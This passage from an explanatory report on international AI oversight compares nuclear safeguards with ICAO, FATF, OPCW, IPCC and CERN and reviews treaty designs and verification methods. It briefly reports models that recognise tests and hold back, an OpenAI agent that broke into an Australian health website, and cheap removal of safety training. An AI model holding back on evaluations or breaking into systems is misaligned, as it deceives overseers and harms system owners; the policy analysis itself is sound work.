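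They also argued that the danger of nuclear weapons was known and measurable from the start, whereas there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. They feared that rushing to control AI could do harm, and preferred to borrow from institutions outside the nuclear field, such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

Their point about software is correct for a finished model, which can be copied in minutes. But they also acknowledged that training AI can require heavy investment and very powerful supercomputers. Training a model's successor or running the model for millions of people takes thousands of chips, which inspectors could monitor even though they could not stop the model file from spreading.

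Researchers who favour controlling chips accept that it is less secure than controlling uranium. Hatz reports two weaknesses from a 2024 study led by Girish Sastry: chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. In response to researchers who doubt that inspectors could verify AI agreements as robustly as nuclear ones, she cites Mauricio Baker's 2023 analysis of how nuclear arms control agreements had succeeded and failed. Baker argued that verifying AI agreements could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had already handled, if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance.

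### Open weights

When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. The developer cannot recall the copies, even by deleting the original file. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and free software lets people run compressed versions on home computers.

Users can also remove a developer's safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten specially written examples, for less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. These changes take almost no computing power, so a rule based on training compute would miss them.

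The same experiment also succeeded on a closed model, a commercial OpenAI model that customers could adjust over the internet. OpenAI could close a customer's account or withdraw the service, but a developer has neither option once people have downloaded a model's weights.

Open weights are therefore more like a bomb that anyone can copy than a bomb design. A published weapon design is of limited use without plutonium, but a smaller AI model can run on hardware that millions of people already own. Chip inspections would not solve this, because trying to register every home computer would be useless and intolerable.

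An agency could still act before a developer publishes a model's weights. Training and testing a frontier model takes months in a few data centres, and during that time an inspector could require an outside assessment of what might happen if the weights became public. Once a dangerous model is public, the agency could only warn governments and help them prepare. The same would apply if someone stole a closed model's weights, so inspectors would also need to check how well companies protect them.

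Gomes opposes simply restricting open models. He argues that people who lose access will turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips or unapproved tools that nobody supervises. Countries without many AI chips would lose one of their few ways to adapt advanced models to their own languages and laws. He instead proposes building security features into chips, under an international institution with a role similar to the IAEA's. This could help with large-scale use, but he acknowledges that older chips without such features would remain in circulation. His argument is strongest for models that pose modest dangers. If a model could help someone cause a pandemic, keeping it out of circulation might be worth driving some users to worse alternatives.

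### Private companies and their secrets

A government could accept international inspection of AI and then impose that obligation on its private laboratories. Inspectors have long worked in privately owned nuclear plants on this basis, in countries such as Japan. The difference between AI, where private companies lead development, and the first nuclear weapons, which governments built, therefore matters less for the law than it might seem.

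Without such a law, inspectors depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested some companies' models before release, but it cannot compel a company to cooperate, nor can it block a release it considers unsafe. For this reason, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six ways of governing AI, rates the institute as "failing" on the power to correct AI systems. An international agency that relied on voluntary access would have the same weakness.

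Protecting secrets is harder in AI inspections. Nuclear inspectors can limit what they learn by concentrating on nuclear material, but an AI inspector who could read a model's code and copy its weights would have the company's most valuable product, and possibly a dangerous one. Researchers therefore look for checks that reveal only whether a company has followed a rule. For example, a sealed computer that neither side controls could rerun some of the computing work a company had declared and report only whether the results matched.

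### The same chips for harmless and dangerous work

Like AI chips, nuclear material has both peaceful and military uses, but the level of enrichment helps to distinguish them. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons generally use about 90%. AI chips have no equivalent measure, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than nuclear material or even the machines that make DNA. So an agency that wanted to permit ordinary AI services while restricting certain training runs would have to check what the chips were doing.

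*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking AI activities, covering only those that use thousands of chips for several months. It draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. RAND, an American research institute, published it as a working paper before formal peer review.

| Method | How it would work | State of development |
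|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep protected logs of their activity | Some features are common, but their use for verification raises unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Devices read the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Proposed; some versions might fit existing chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters record signals such as electricity use | Small laboratory tests |
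| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Ready to start, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Ready to start, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Already common, but hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet or are untested against a determined opponent. They expected operators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. The three methods that depend on people could start sooner. Their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were, and a government that punishes dissent would have an advantage in hiding one.

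*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most encouraging laboratory test so far. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current for about 23 hours. His software learned the normal pattern of permitted work and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. It detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours. The sensor sits outside the chip, so the operator's software cannot switch it off.

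Earlier studies used examples to teach software to recognise AI training. Kimpson reports that the software was right 97 or 98% of the time, but that detection fell as low as 43% against some disguises that were not among the examples. His own method avoids this weakness because it needs no examples of cheating. But it relies on a recording of normal work, and if an operator corrupts that recording, the system can miss hidden training without giving any warning. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and test the alarm themselves.

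The test also involved a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 1/600 the size of a model with 100 billion. Kimpson did not test an opponent who kept adjusting methods to defeat the detector. The result may not hold for 29,000 chips working together, although a large operation might be harder to disguise.

Recognising the type of work is also easier than measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, but the limit is much tighter if inspectors can also rerun the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, so that inspectors could later check the operator's account against the record.

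In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about both the politics and the technology. They argued that workable ways to verify some international AI agreements already exist in theory, but they expected severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile devices that contain AI, such as weapons. A drone can carry its own chip and model, so counting chips in data centres would reveal little about what the drone can do.

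### Judging what a model can do

Inspectors could know everything about every chip and still be uncertain about the models. Rost considers this the main flaw in the nuclear comparison. He argues that an inspector can count centrifuges and measure uranium without being as capable as the people who built the plant, but must be as capable as an AI system to check what it can do. Tests can reveal abilities a model has, but cannot prove that it lacks a particular one.

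The first part of this argument goes too far, because inspectors can often recognise a success they could not repeat. If a model breaks into a well-protected test computer, the inspectors know it can do so, even if none of them could have done it. Similarly, they can use a computer to check a model's mathematical proof, even if none of them could have written it.

Rost makes a stronger case that it is hard to prove an ability is absent. If the model fails to break in, it may be incapable, the testers may have given it poor instructions, or it may be holding back. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised tests with up to 80% accuracy and could change their behaviour. He also says some models now complete cybersecurity tasks that would normally require a professional with more than ten years of experience. Few inspectorates could hire enough people at that level to design sufficiently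 difficult tests, and the companies would be competing for the same staff.

An agency could avoid part of the problem by checking whether developers follow agreed procedures. Inspectors could confirm that a company gave outside testers the real model and enough time, that the testers used an agreed set of tasks, and that the company did not alter the model between testing and release. This is closer to nuclear inspection because it produces records that a reasonably skilled person can check. Baker and colleagues think that much of the verification problem is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, whatever rule states choose. Once inspectors have identified the right model, specialists can retest it as methods improve.

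However, good procedure does not guarantee a safe model. Baker and colleagues warn that even if inspectors could prove that a model had scored below a limit on a particular test, someone would still have to establish that the limit was low enough. The IAEA and its critics similarly disagree about whether 8 kg of plutonium is too high a threshold, but they can base their answers on how bombs work. Researchers do not yet understand AI well enough to say which test score would show that a model is safe.

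## Other international technical bodies as models

Uranium is an odd comparison for AI, which private companies sell to millions of customers. States have created other international bodies to deal with problems that are in some ways more like AI, including disputed science, complicated products that cross borders, money that moves through private banks, and factories that could make either dyes or nerve gas.

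### The IPCC: scientists write, governments approve

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review published work for the panel, which does no research of its own, and they answer thousands of comments from experts and governments on their drafts. Delegates from the 195 member governments then meet the lead authors, usually for about a week, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report's chapters without rewriting them.

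Governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved in this way. The first report came out in 1990 and helped start talks on the UN climate convention, which states signed two years later.

The drawback became clear in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve a summary on cutting emissions. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed how much each group emitted. Several governments feared that others would use this information against them in the climate negotiations, and the delegates removed the figures. They remained in the full report, but few ministers read it.

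Approval does not commit governments to act on the findings either. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming at the UN climate conference, although governments had asked for the report and, two months earlier, had approved its summary.

If governments approved the UN Scientific Panel's reports line by line, the United States and China would have endorsed a description of AI's risks. But either could delete an unwelcome sentence about its own companies. The process would also be slow, judging by the IPCC's sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, an advantage the UN's AI panel lacks.

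### ICAO: auditing the regulators

A convention signed in Chicago in December 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states. Its Council adopts standards for matters such as pilots' licences, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation. A state that does not follow a standard must report the difference. Airlines and manufacturers answer to their national regulators, and other countries accept a regulator's certificates if the regulator meets ICAO's minimum standards.

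This arrangement depends on regulators doing their job, so ICAO has audited its members since 1999. The auditors examine a country's aviation laws, its staff and how it licenses and supervises airlines. They do not certify airlines themselves.

In early 2015, auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found that Thailand's regulator had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea soon refused new flights by Thai airlines. In June ICAO published a red flag against Thailand, and in December the United States downgraded the country's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from adding American routes. ICAO itself did not ban any flights. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017.

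An AI body of this type would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and check whether each government could enforce them. Its auditors would study the national regulator's work and might never need to see a company's model weights, which would remove one of the main objections to inspection. However, most countries have no AI regulator to audit, and aviation standards draw on decades of crashes with established causes. The Chicago convention also covers only civil aircraft, and the UN's AI bodies have a similar limit.

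ICAO's rules on accidents may be easier to copy. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it can take part. Investigators aim to prevent another accident, without assigning blame. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would have led an international inquiry into the OpenAI agent that broke into its health statistics website in June 2026, and the United States could have sent representatives. No such rule exists, so Australia has no established right to information from an American laboratory.

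### The Financial Action Task Force: a list that banks read

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989, and the task force published 40 recommendations against money laundering the following April. It could work this quickly because no parliament had to ratify anything. Its members are 38 countries and territories, including the United States, China and India, and two regional organisations. Russia is still listed as a member, but the others suspended it in February 2023. Regional partner bodies extend the system to more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026).

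Members evaluate one another. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains that evaluators grade each country on whether its laws meet the recommendations and, separately, on how well the system works in practice, rated from "high" to "low" against 11 goals. The second set of grades is there so that a country can't do well just by passing an excellent law it never uses.

A country on the grey list has serious weaknesses and has agreed to fix them by set dates under closer monitoring. The blacklist is for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Neither list legally binds banks. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) points out that American banks' duties come from American law, and that a grey listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer with a link to the country. But banks consider the lists when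 they assess risk, and some turn customers away to avoid the trouble.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduced capital flows into emerging and developing countries by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

The FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). It wanted Monaco to make prosecutions easier and confiscate more suspicious assets. In response, Monaco created an offence of "presumed money laundering", and convictions rose from three in 2021 to 28 in 2025, according to Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*. The listing may explain only part of this increase, because the 2021 figure dates from three years before it. The FATF took Monaco off the list on 30 October 2026.

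The FATF's rules also rely on private companies to do the first checks. Banks must find out who their customers are, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicions to the authorities. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that sellers of AI chips should also have to find out who their customers are. A cloud company already knows who rents its computers and roughly how many they use, so it could notice an unusually large training run sooner than a visiting inspector.

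The FATF's system is hardest on countries with the fewest officials. FATF president Giles Thomson said evaluators had rated 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. An AI list could have the same bias. Countries with no frontier laboratory might lose access to chips because their ministries could not complete the paperwork, while countries where companies build the most dangerous systems got good ratings because their regulators are competent.

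### The OPCW: inspectors in private factories

The chemical industry resembles AI more than nuclear power does, because private companies dominate it and nearly all of its work is harmless. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the organisation's designers modelled it on the IAEA.

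OPCW members declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and the OPCW visits a selection of them to check the declarations. By 2015 it had carried out 3,000 industrial inspections, and more than 80 of its members had plants covered by the rules, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015). National law gives the inspectors access. In Britain, companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must provide information and admit OPCW inspectors, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero says.

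Companies accepted this partly because they had helped design it. American chemical manufacturers took part in the negotiations and trial inspections. They also had a commercial reason to want the United States to join, because from 2000 the convention would bar members from trading some chemicals with countries that stayed out. The US Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

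The convention has a stronger tool for suspected cheating, the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at any site in another member state, which cannot refuse it. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. To protect secrets, the inspected state can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is hiding nothing illegal.

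No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. One reason is that the accusing state may have to reveal how it learned of the site. The accusing state would also be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return.

Syria would have been an obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up the weapons it declared. International investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. In April 2018, a week after an attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three suspected chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. OPCW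 inspectors had visited one of the sites, a research centre at Barzah, the year before the bombing and reported no breach. A challenge inspection might have settled whether the suspicions were right, although Syria had a long record of obstructing investigators and might have emptied the sites first.

The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. As with Syria's secret reactor, real progress came after Assad fell. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the old regime told investigators about undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2026). In March 2026, the Security Council heard that Syria should perhaps have declared at least two of the places inspectors visited in 2025, and that war in the region had put further visits on hold, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security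 Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

The convention banning biological weapons took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors or other system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it but, according to Wasil and colleagues, employed more than 50,000 people in a secret weapons programme that came to light only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001. American officials argued that it would expose companies' secrets and still miss work in laboratories that states had no duty to declare. Inspections of AI could miss work in small data centres for the same reason.

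The OPCW's experience suggests that private companies will let foreign inspectors in if the law requires it, competitors face the same rule and the visit has limits. But the OPCW's routine work depends on a list of named chemicals that a laboratory can identify, and nobody has such a list for dangerous AI. Powerful states also made exceptions for themselves. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The United States would very probably want the same protection for an AI laboratory.

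### CERN: one laboratory instead of many

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. Its members, 25 states as of 2025, pay according to their national income. The founding treaty excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, after spending about $2 billion on it. The following year CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN's member governments share its costs under a treaty, which helped its collider survive the kind of budget disputes that ended the American project. Politics still affects CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

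A joint AI laboratory modelled on CERN could give researchers from smaller countries enough computing power to study advanced models, and it could work on safety problems that companies neglect. But it would have commercial rivals, which CERN did not. The big technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment, while CERN's yearly budget is well under two billion. Open publication would also be a danger if the laboratory produced a model that could help someone make a weapon.

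Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported a "CERN for AI" for the last years of work on human-level AI. The strictest version of this proposal would make the most dangerous research illegal anywhere else. As Wasil points out, someone would then have to detect secret projects outside the laboratory. This version would therefore require an inspectorate, which CERN has never needed because any country is free to build its own collider.

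### The bodies compared

The last column gives the time from the first serious proposal to the first useful result. Others might choose a different starting date for some of these bodies.

| Body | Legal basis | Members | What it checks | Access to private firms | Sanction | Years to first results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Decisions of two UN bodies | 195 | Published research | None | None | 3, to a report |
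| ICAO | Treaty | 193 | National regulators | Through regulators | Public warning; other states restrict flights | 4, to standards; 55, to compulsory audits |
| FATF | Political agreement | 38 jurisdictions, 2 regional organisations | National laws and how well they work | Through regulators | Public listing; banks become wary | Under 1, to standards |
| OPCW | Treaty | 193 | Chemicals and plants | Direct | Loss of rights; referral to the UN | 13, to inspections |
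| CERN | Treaty | 25 | Nothing | None | None | 8, to a working accelerator |
| IAEA | Treaty | About 180 | Nuclear material | Direct | Referral to the Security Council | About 16, to inspections |

Standards and reports took four years or less, while inspections took more than a decade. ICAO had standards for half a century before it audited every member against them. States that want early results for AI could follow the same order and agree on testing standards first, though the systems they want to control may change greatly before inspections begin.

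### What the nuclear comparison hides

Unlike the IAEA, ICAO and the FATF do not depend on the Security Council and its vetoes. They publish a judgement on a country, and other governments, airlines and banks decide for themselves whether to keep doing business with it. This pressure is weaker than sanctions in any single case, but states can apply it many times a year and remove it as soon as the problem is fixed.

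The FATF and the OPCW also deal with different suspects from the IAEA's. IAEA inspectors enter private plants, but they are checking whether the government is diverting material to weapons. Money launderers are usually criminals whom the government would like to catch, and a chemical company might break the rules without any minister knowing. With AI, the violator could be a private laboratory or the government itself. If a laboratory hides a dangerous experiment from its own government, that government and international inspectors want the same information. If the government ordered the experiment, it would oppose the inspectors, who would face the difficulties that the IAEA faced in Iran.

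Some AI regulation follows models other than nuclear oversight. Hatz observes that the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law, which lets an authority keep a product off the market until the maker shows that it meets the rules.

Relying on markets also causes problems. Export controls work partly by denying buyers access to a market. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which several dozen states coordinate controls on military and dual-use goods, makes decisions by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that after invading Ukraine, Russia blocked updates to the control lists, and the other members had to act outside the arrangement. An AI body that relied on trade would need a way to make decisions without the consent of the country it was trying to restrain.

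### When the leading states host the leading firms

FATF evaluators visited the United States in March 2026, and their report came out on 1 December. They rated the country "high" or "substantial" on nine of the 11 practical goals and found that it fully or largely met 30 of the 40 recommendations, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes the FATF as calling the American system "mature and highly capable" but criticising "longstanding gaps". The worst gap concerns who really owns American companies, an area the evaluators rated "low", according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an article on Pycraft's own website.

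The United States, by contrast, had been loosening its rules on disclosing company ownership. A law that took effect in 2024 required tens of millions of companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In August 2026, after the evaluators' visit but before their report, the Treasury made permanent an exemption for every company formed in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

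The FATF placed the United States under enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to correct the main weaknesses, but did not add it to the grey list. Favouritism towards the FATF's most powerful member does not fully explain this, since Canada received the milder regular follow-up with only six "substantial" ratings and no higher ones. The main difficulty is that the FATF has less leverage over the United States than over smaller countries. Monaco changed its criminal law because its banks need the rest of the financial system, but no bank can treat the United States as an outsider, since the rest of the system runs largely on dollars.

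American regulators can punish foreign banks. Canada's TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in penalties after processing more than $400 million for a money-laundering network. Market pressure works well when countries at the centre of a market apply it to those at the edge. With AI, most of the world would have to apply it to the countries at the centre, and any country that shut them out would lose access to the best models.

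Pressure from other countries has sometimes moved a national regulator. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, the American regulator, which had let Boeing do much of the certification work itself, at first insisted that the plane was safe. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, dozens of other countries followed, and the United States did the same two days later. These countries could act because airlines had other aircraft to fly and because everyone could see the crashes. A government that blocked one company's AI models might find a substitute, but it would often have no public event to justify the decision.

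Italy tried something similar with AI. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Italy is a medium-sized market, but its demands required little of OpenAI.

A company's choice depends on that cost. Suppose a company earns $60 billion a year, $15 billion of it from countries that together demand an outside safety test. If the test and the delay cost $3 billion a year, the company will accept the test. If the countries demand that it stop developing more capable models, and stopping would cost $40 billion, it will give up the $15 billion instead. Countries could therefore use exclusion to enforce testing, disclosure and incident reporting much more easily than a limit on capabilities. Like the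 EU's powers, exclusion would not cover models that a company never puts on the market.

The company's government may interfere too. Washington could forbid the company to hand over test results, or threaten tariffs on the countries that ask for them. It could also cut off those countries' supply of chips and models, and its export controls show that it has the means.

Neither the United States nor China could do much to the other's laboratories in this way, because the leading American laboratories do not offer their models in China and anyone can download Chinese open models without buying them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union traded little and relied on reciprocal inspections instead. Under the START I treaty, which took effect in 1994, American inspectors kept a round-the-clock presence at a Russian missile factory and could check any vehicle large enough to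 carry a missile. Each side accepted the intrusion because it received the same access in return. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might borrow from these treaties. But the inspections depended entirely on relations between Washington and Moscow. Inspections under the successor treaty, New START, stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

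## Designs for an AI oversight agency

The day after the Bridgetown summit, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he again wanted independent oversight to back the framework. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account. He did not say which organisation would hold AI makers to account.

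Researchers have proposed more specific designs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an agency to inspect companies' projects and data centres, and a treaty to keep advanced chips away from countries that reject its rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and eleven others, 2023) suggested certifying whole countries instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, which its leaders expect to kill everyone if companies build it with today's methods. In 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. China's organisation, WAICO, is much milder than the other three and is the only one that states have begun to set up.

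| | Inspection agency with a chip treaty | Certification of countries | Treaty against superintelligence | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | US allies first, probably without China | Any state that meets the standards | A coalition led by the United States and China | Any state |
| What it regulates | Frontier training runs and large data centres | National rules on civilian AI | Training, AI chips and some research | Nothing, judging by its listed functions |
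| What triggers oversight | A training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP | An application for certification, then regular review | Training above 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 advanced chips in one cluster | Nothing |
| Who inspects | National institutes, and later the agency | The organisation audits governments, which supervise companies | The coalition's technical body | Nobody |
| What happens on a breach | The country loses access to advanced chips | The country loses its certificate and some of its trade | Sanctions, and in the last resort sabotage or force | No penalty among its listed functions |
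| What members gain | Chips, help with using AI, and assurance about rivals | Open markets and chips | Protection from superintelligence, with continued use of existing AI | Training and access to technology |

### Inspecting companies and withholding chips

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would both spread its technology's benefits and check that nobody develops it unsafely. He expected it to grow slowly out of work that governments already do. Companies would first have to tell their own government about a planned training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and later explain in writing why it was acceptably safe. National testing institutes would evaluate the models and compare their testing methods, and governments would turn the best methods into shared standards.

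The agency could start by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and whether outside auditors' findings matched them. Visits to data centres would come last. Inspectors might open a few randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment, without reading the company's code. Belfield did not expect these visits soon, because the IAEA took about thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections.

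An agency of this kind could report a breach but not punish it, so he added a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT. Article III of the NPT forbids members to supply a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or the equipment for processing it, unless the material is under safeguards. Under the chip agreement, members would likewise sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Otherwise a country could become a "compute haven", using weak rules to attract developers as a tax haven uses low taxes to attract companies.

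AI chips suit this purpose in two ways. They go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile them and then ignore its suppliers. They also make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, by Belfield's figures, so the controls would not affect ordinary electronics. A registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

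He admitted that the agreement would encourage smuggling, rival chip industries and training methods that need fewer chips. Like the NPT, it would also divide countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. He thought China, which has the second-largest share of the world's computing power, would probably stay out of the agency because of its hostility to American chip controls and because of American fears of espionage. But he argued that existing controls shut China out whatever it does, whereas the agreement would let it back in if it gave assurances that others could verify.

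Events have weakened that reply. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A month earlier, the US Commerce Department had approved large sales to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, under security conditions that Washington set itself. A chip treaty would require the United States to let an international agency's findings influence deals like these, which it now uses as bargaining tools. In January 2025 Trump also revoked the US reporting rule for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the national systems Belfield wanted to build on.

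### Certifying countries

Trager's group proposed an International AI Organization that would deal with governments, which would themselves supervise companies. Its members would agree on minimum standards for licensing, testing and liability. Auditors would check whether each country had put the standards into law and was enforcing them, much as ICAO does in aviation. The organisation would then decide whether to certify the country.

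The penalty for failing certification would be restricted trade. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and would stop exporting AI chips and other specialised inputs to them. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to obtain its own certificate, so each new member would make it more expensive to stay outside. If the certified countries bought 5% of a country's AI-related exports, its government could ignore the restrictions, but at 60% its exporters would be pressing it to apply. The plan depends on large markets joining early, because a club of small countries could never buy enough to create that pressure.

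The United States already has a similar scheme for shrimp. A 1989 law bans imports from countries that the US government has not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its appeal judges ruled in 1998 that the United States could have such a policy but had applied it unfairly, and in 2001 they accepted a revised version. An AI certificate might survive a similar challenge if every country faced the same test and had a fair chance to pass it.

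Goods that contain AI are much harder to identify than goods that contain shrimp. An engineer may have used a model to design a car's brakes, and a customs officer cannot tell by looking at the car. If the ban covered every product made with the help of AI, it would soon cover nearly everything. A narrower ban on AI services and access to models would be easier to apply, but it would put less pressure on a country that exports mainly cars or clothes.

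Belfield saw certifying countries and inspecting projects as two ends of a spectrum. An agency could start by certifying governments, which is less intrusive, and visit data centres only where it doubted the national regulator. Ho and colleagues pointed out that common standards also spare each government the work of deciding by itself which safety rules it needs. This matters most to countries with few experts. But members learn from certification only that a government supervises its companies competently, and a competent government may still choose to build something dangerous. Trager's group limited its proposal to civilian AI, so it would not cover military laboratories.

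### Treaty thresholds

MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, on the assumption that supervising frontier training would not be enough because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could go ahead under monitoring, and any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. The threshold for the ban is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which Belfield puts at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

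*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* justifies counting operations on the grounds that they are fairly easy to define and measure. Older arms treaties also relied on things negotiators could count. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the draft's precedents, named the warships each country had to scrap.

The draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, when developers teach a finished model new skills or behaviour. This limit would apply to models that existed before the treaty. Many of their weights are already public, so no agency could stop people from using these models, but the limit might prevent large improvements to them. It would not stop small changes, such as removing a model's safety training.

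Earlier drafts set their limits in a similar range. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a possible exception for one secure international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Developers between a lower "danger threshold" and that limit would have to prove to a regulator that they were keeping the risk acceptable. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium in legal language borrowed partly from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which compares such proposals, describes one by an author named Bilge that would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and set a further limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵.

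Each tenfold step between these limits makes a large difference to inspectors. The table shows how soon a data centre with 30,000 H100 chips would reach each limit, again assuming the chips run at 40% of their full speed.

| Training compute | What would happen above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training existing models | 2 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all new training | 23 hours |
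| 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The further limit in Bilge's proposal | 24 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Risk assessment and outside tests | 96 days |

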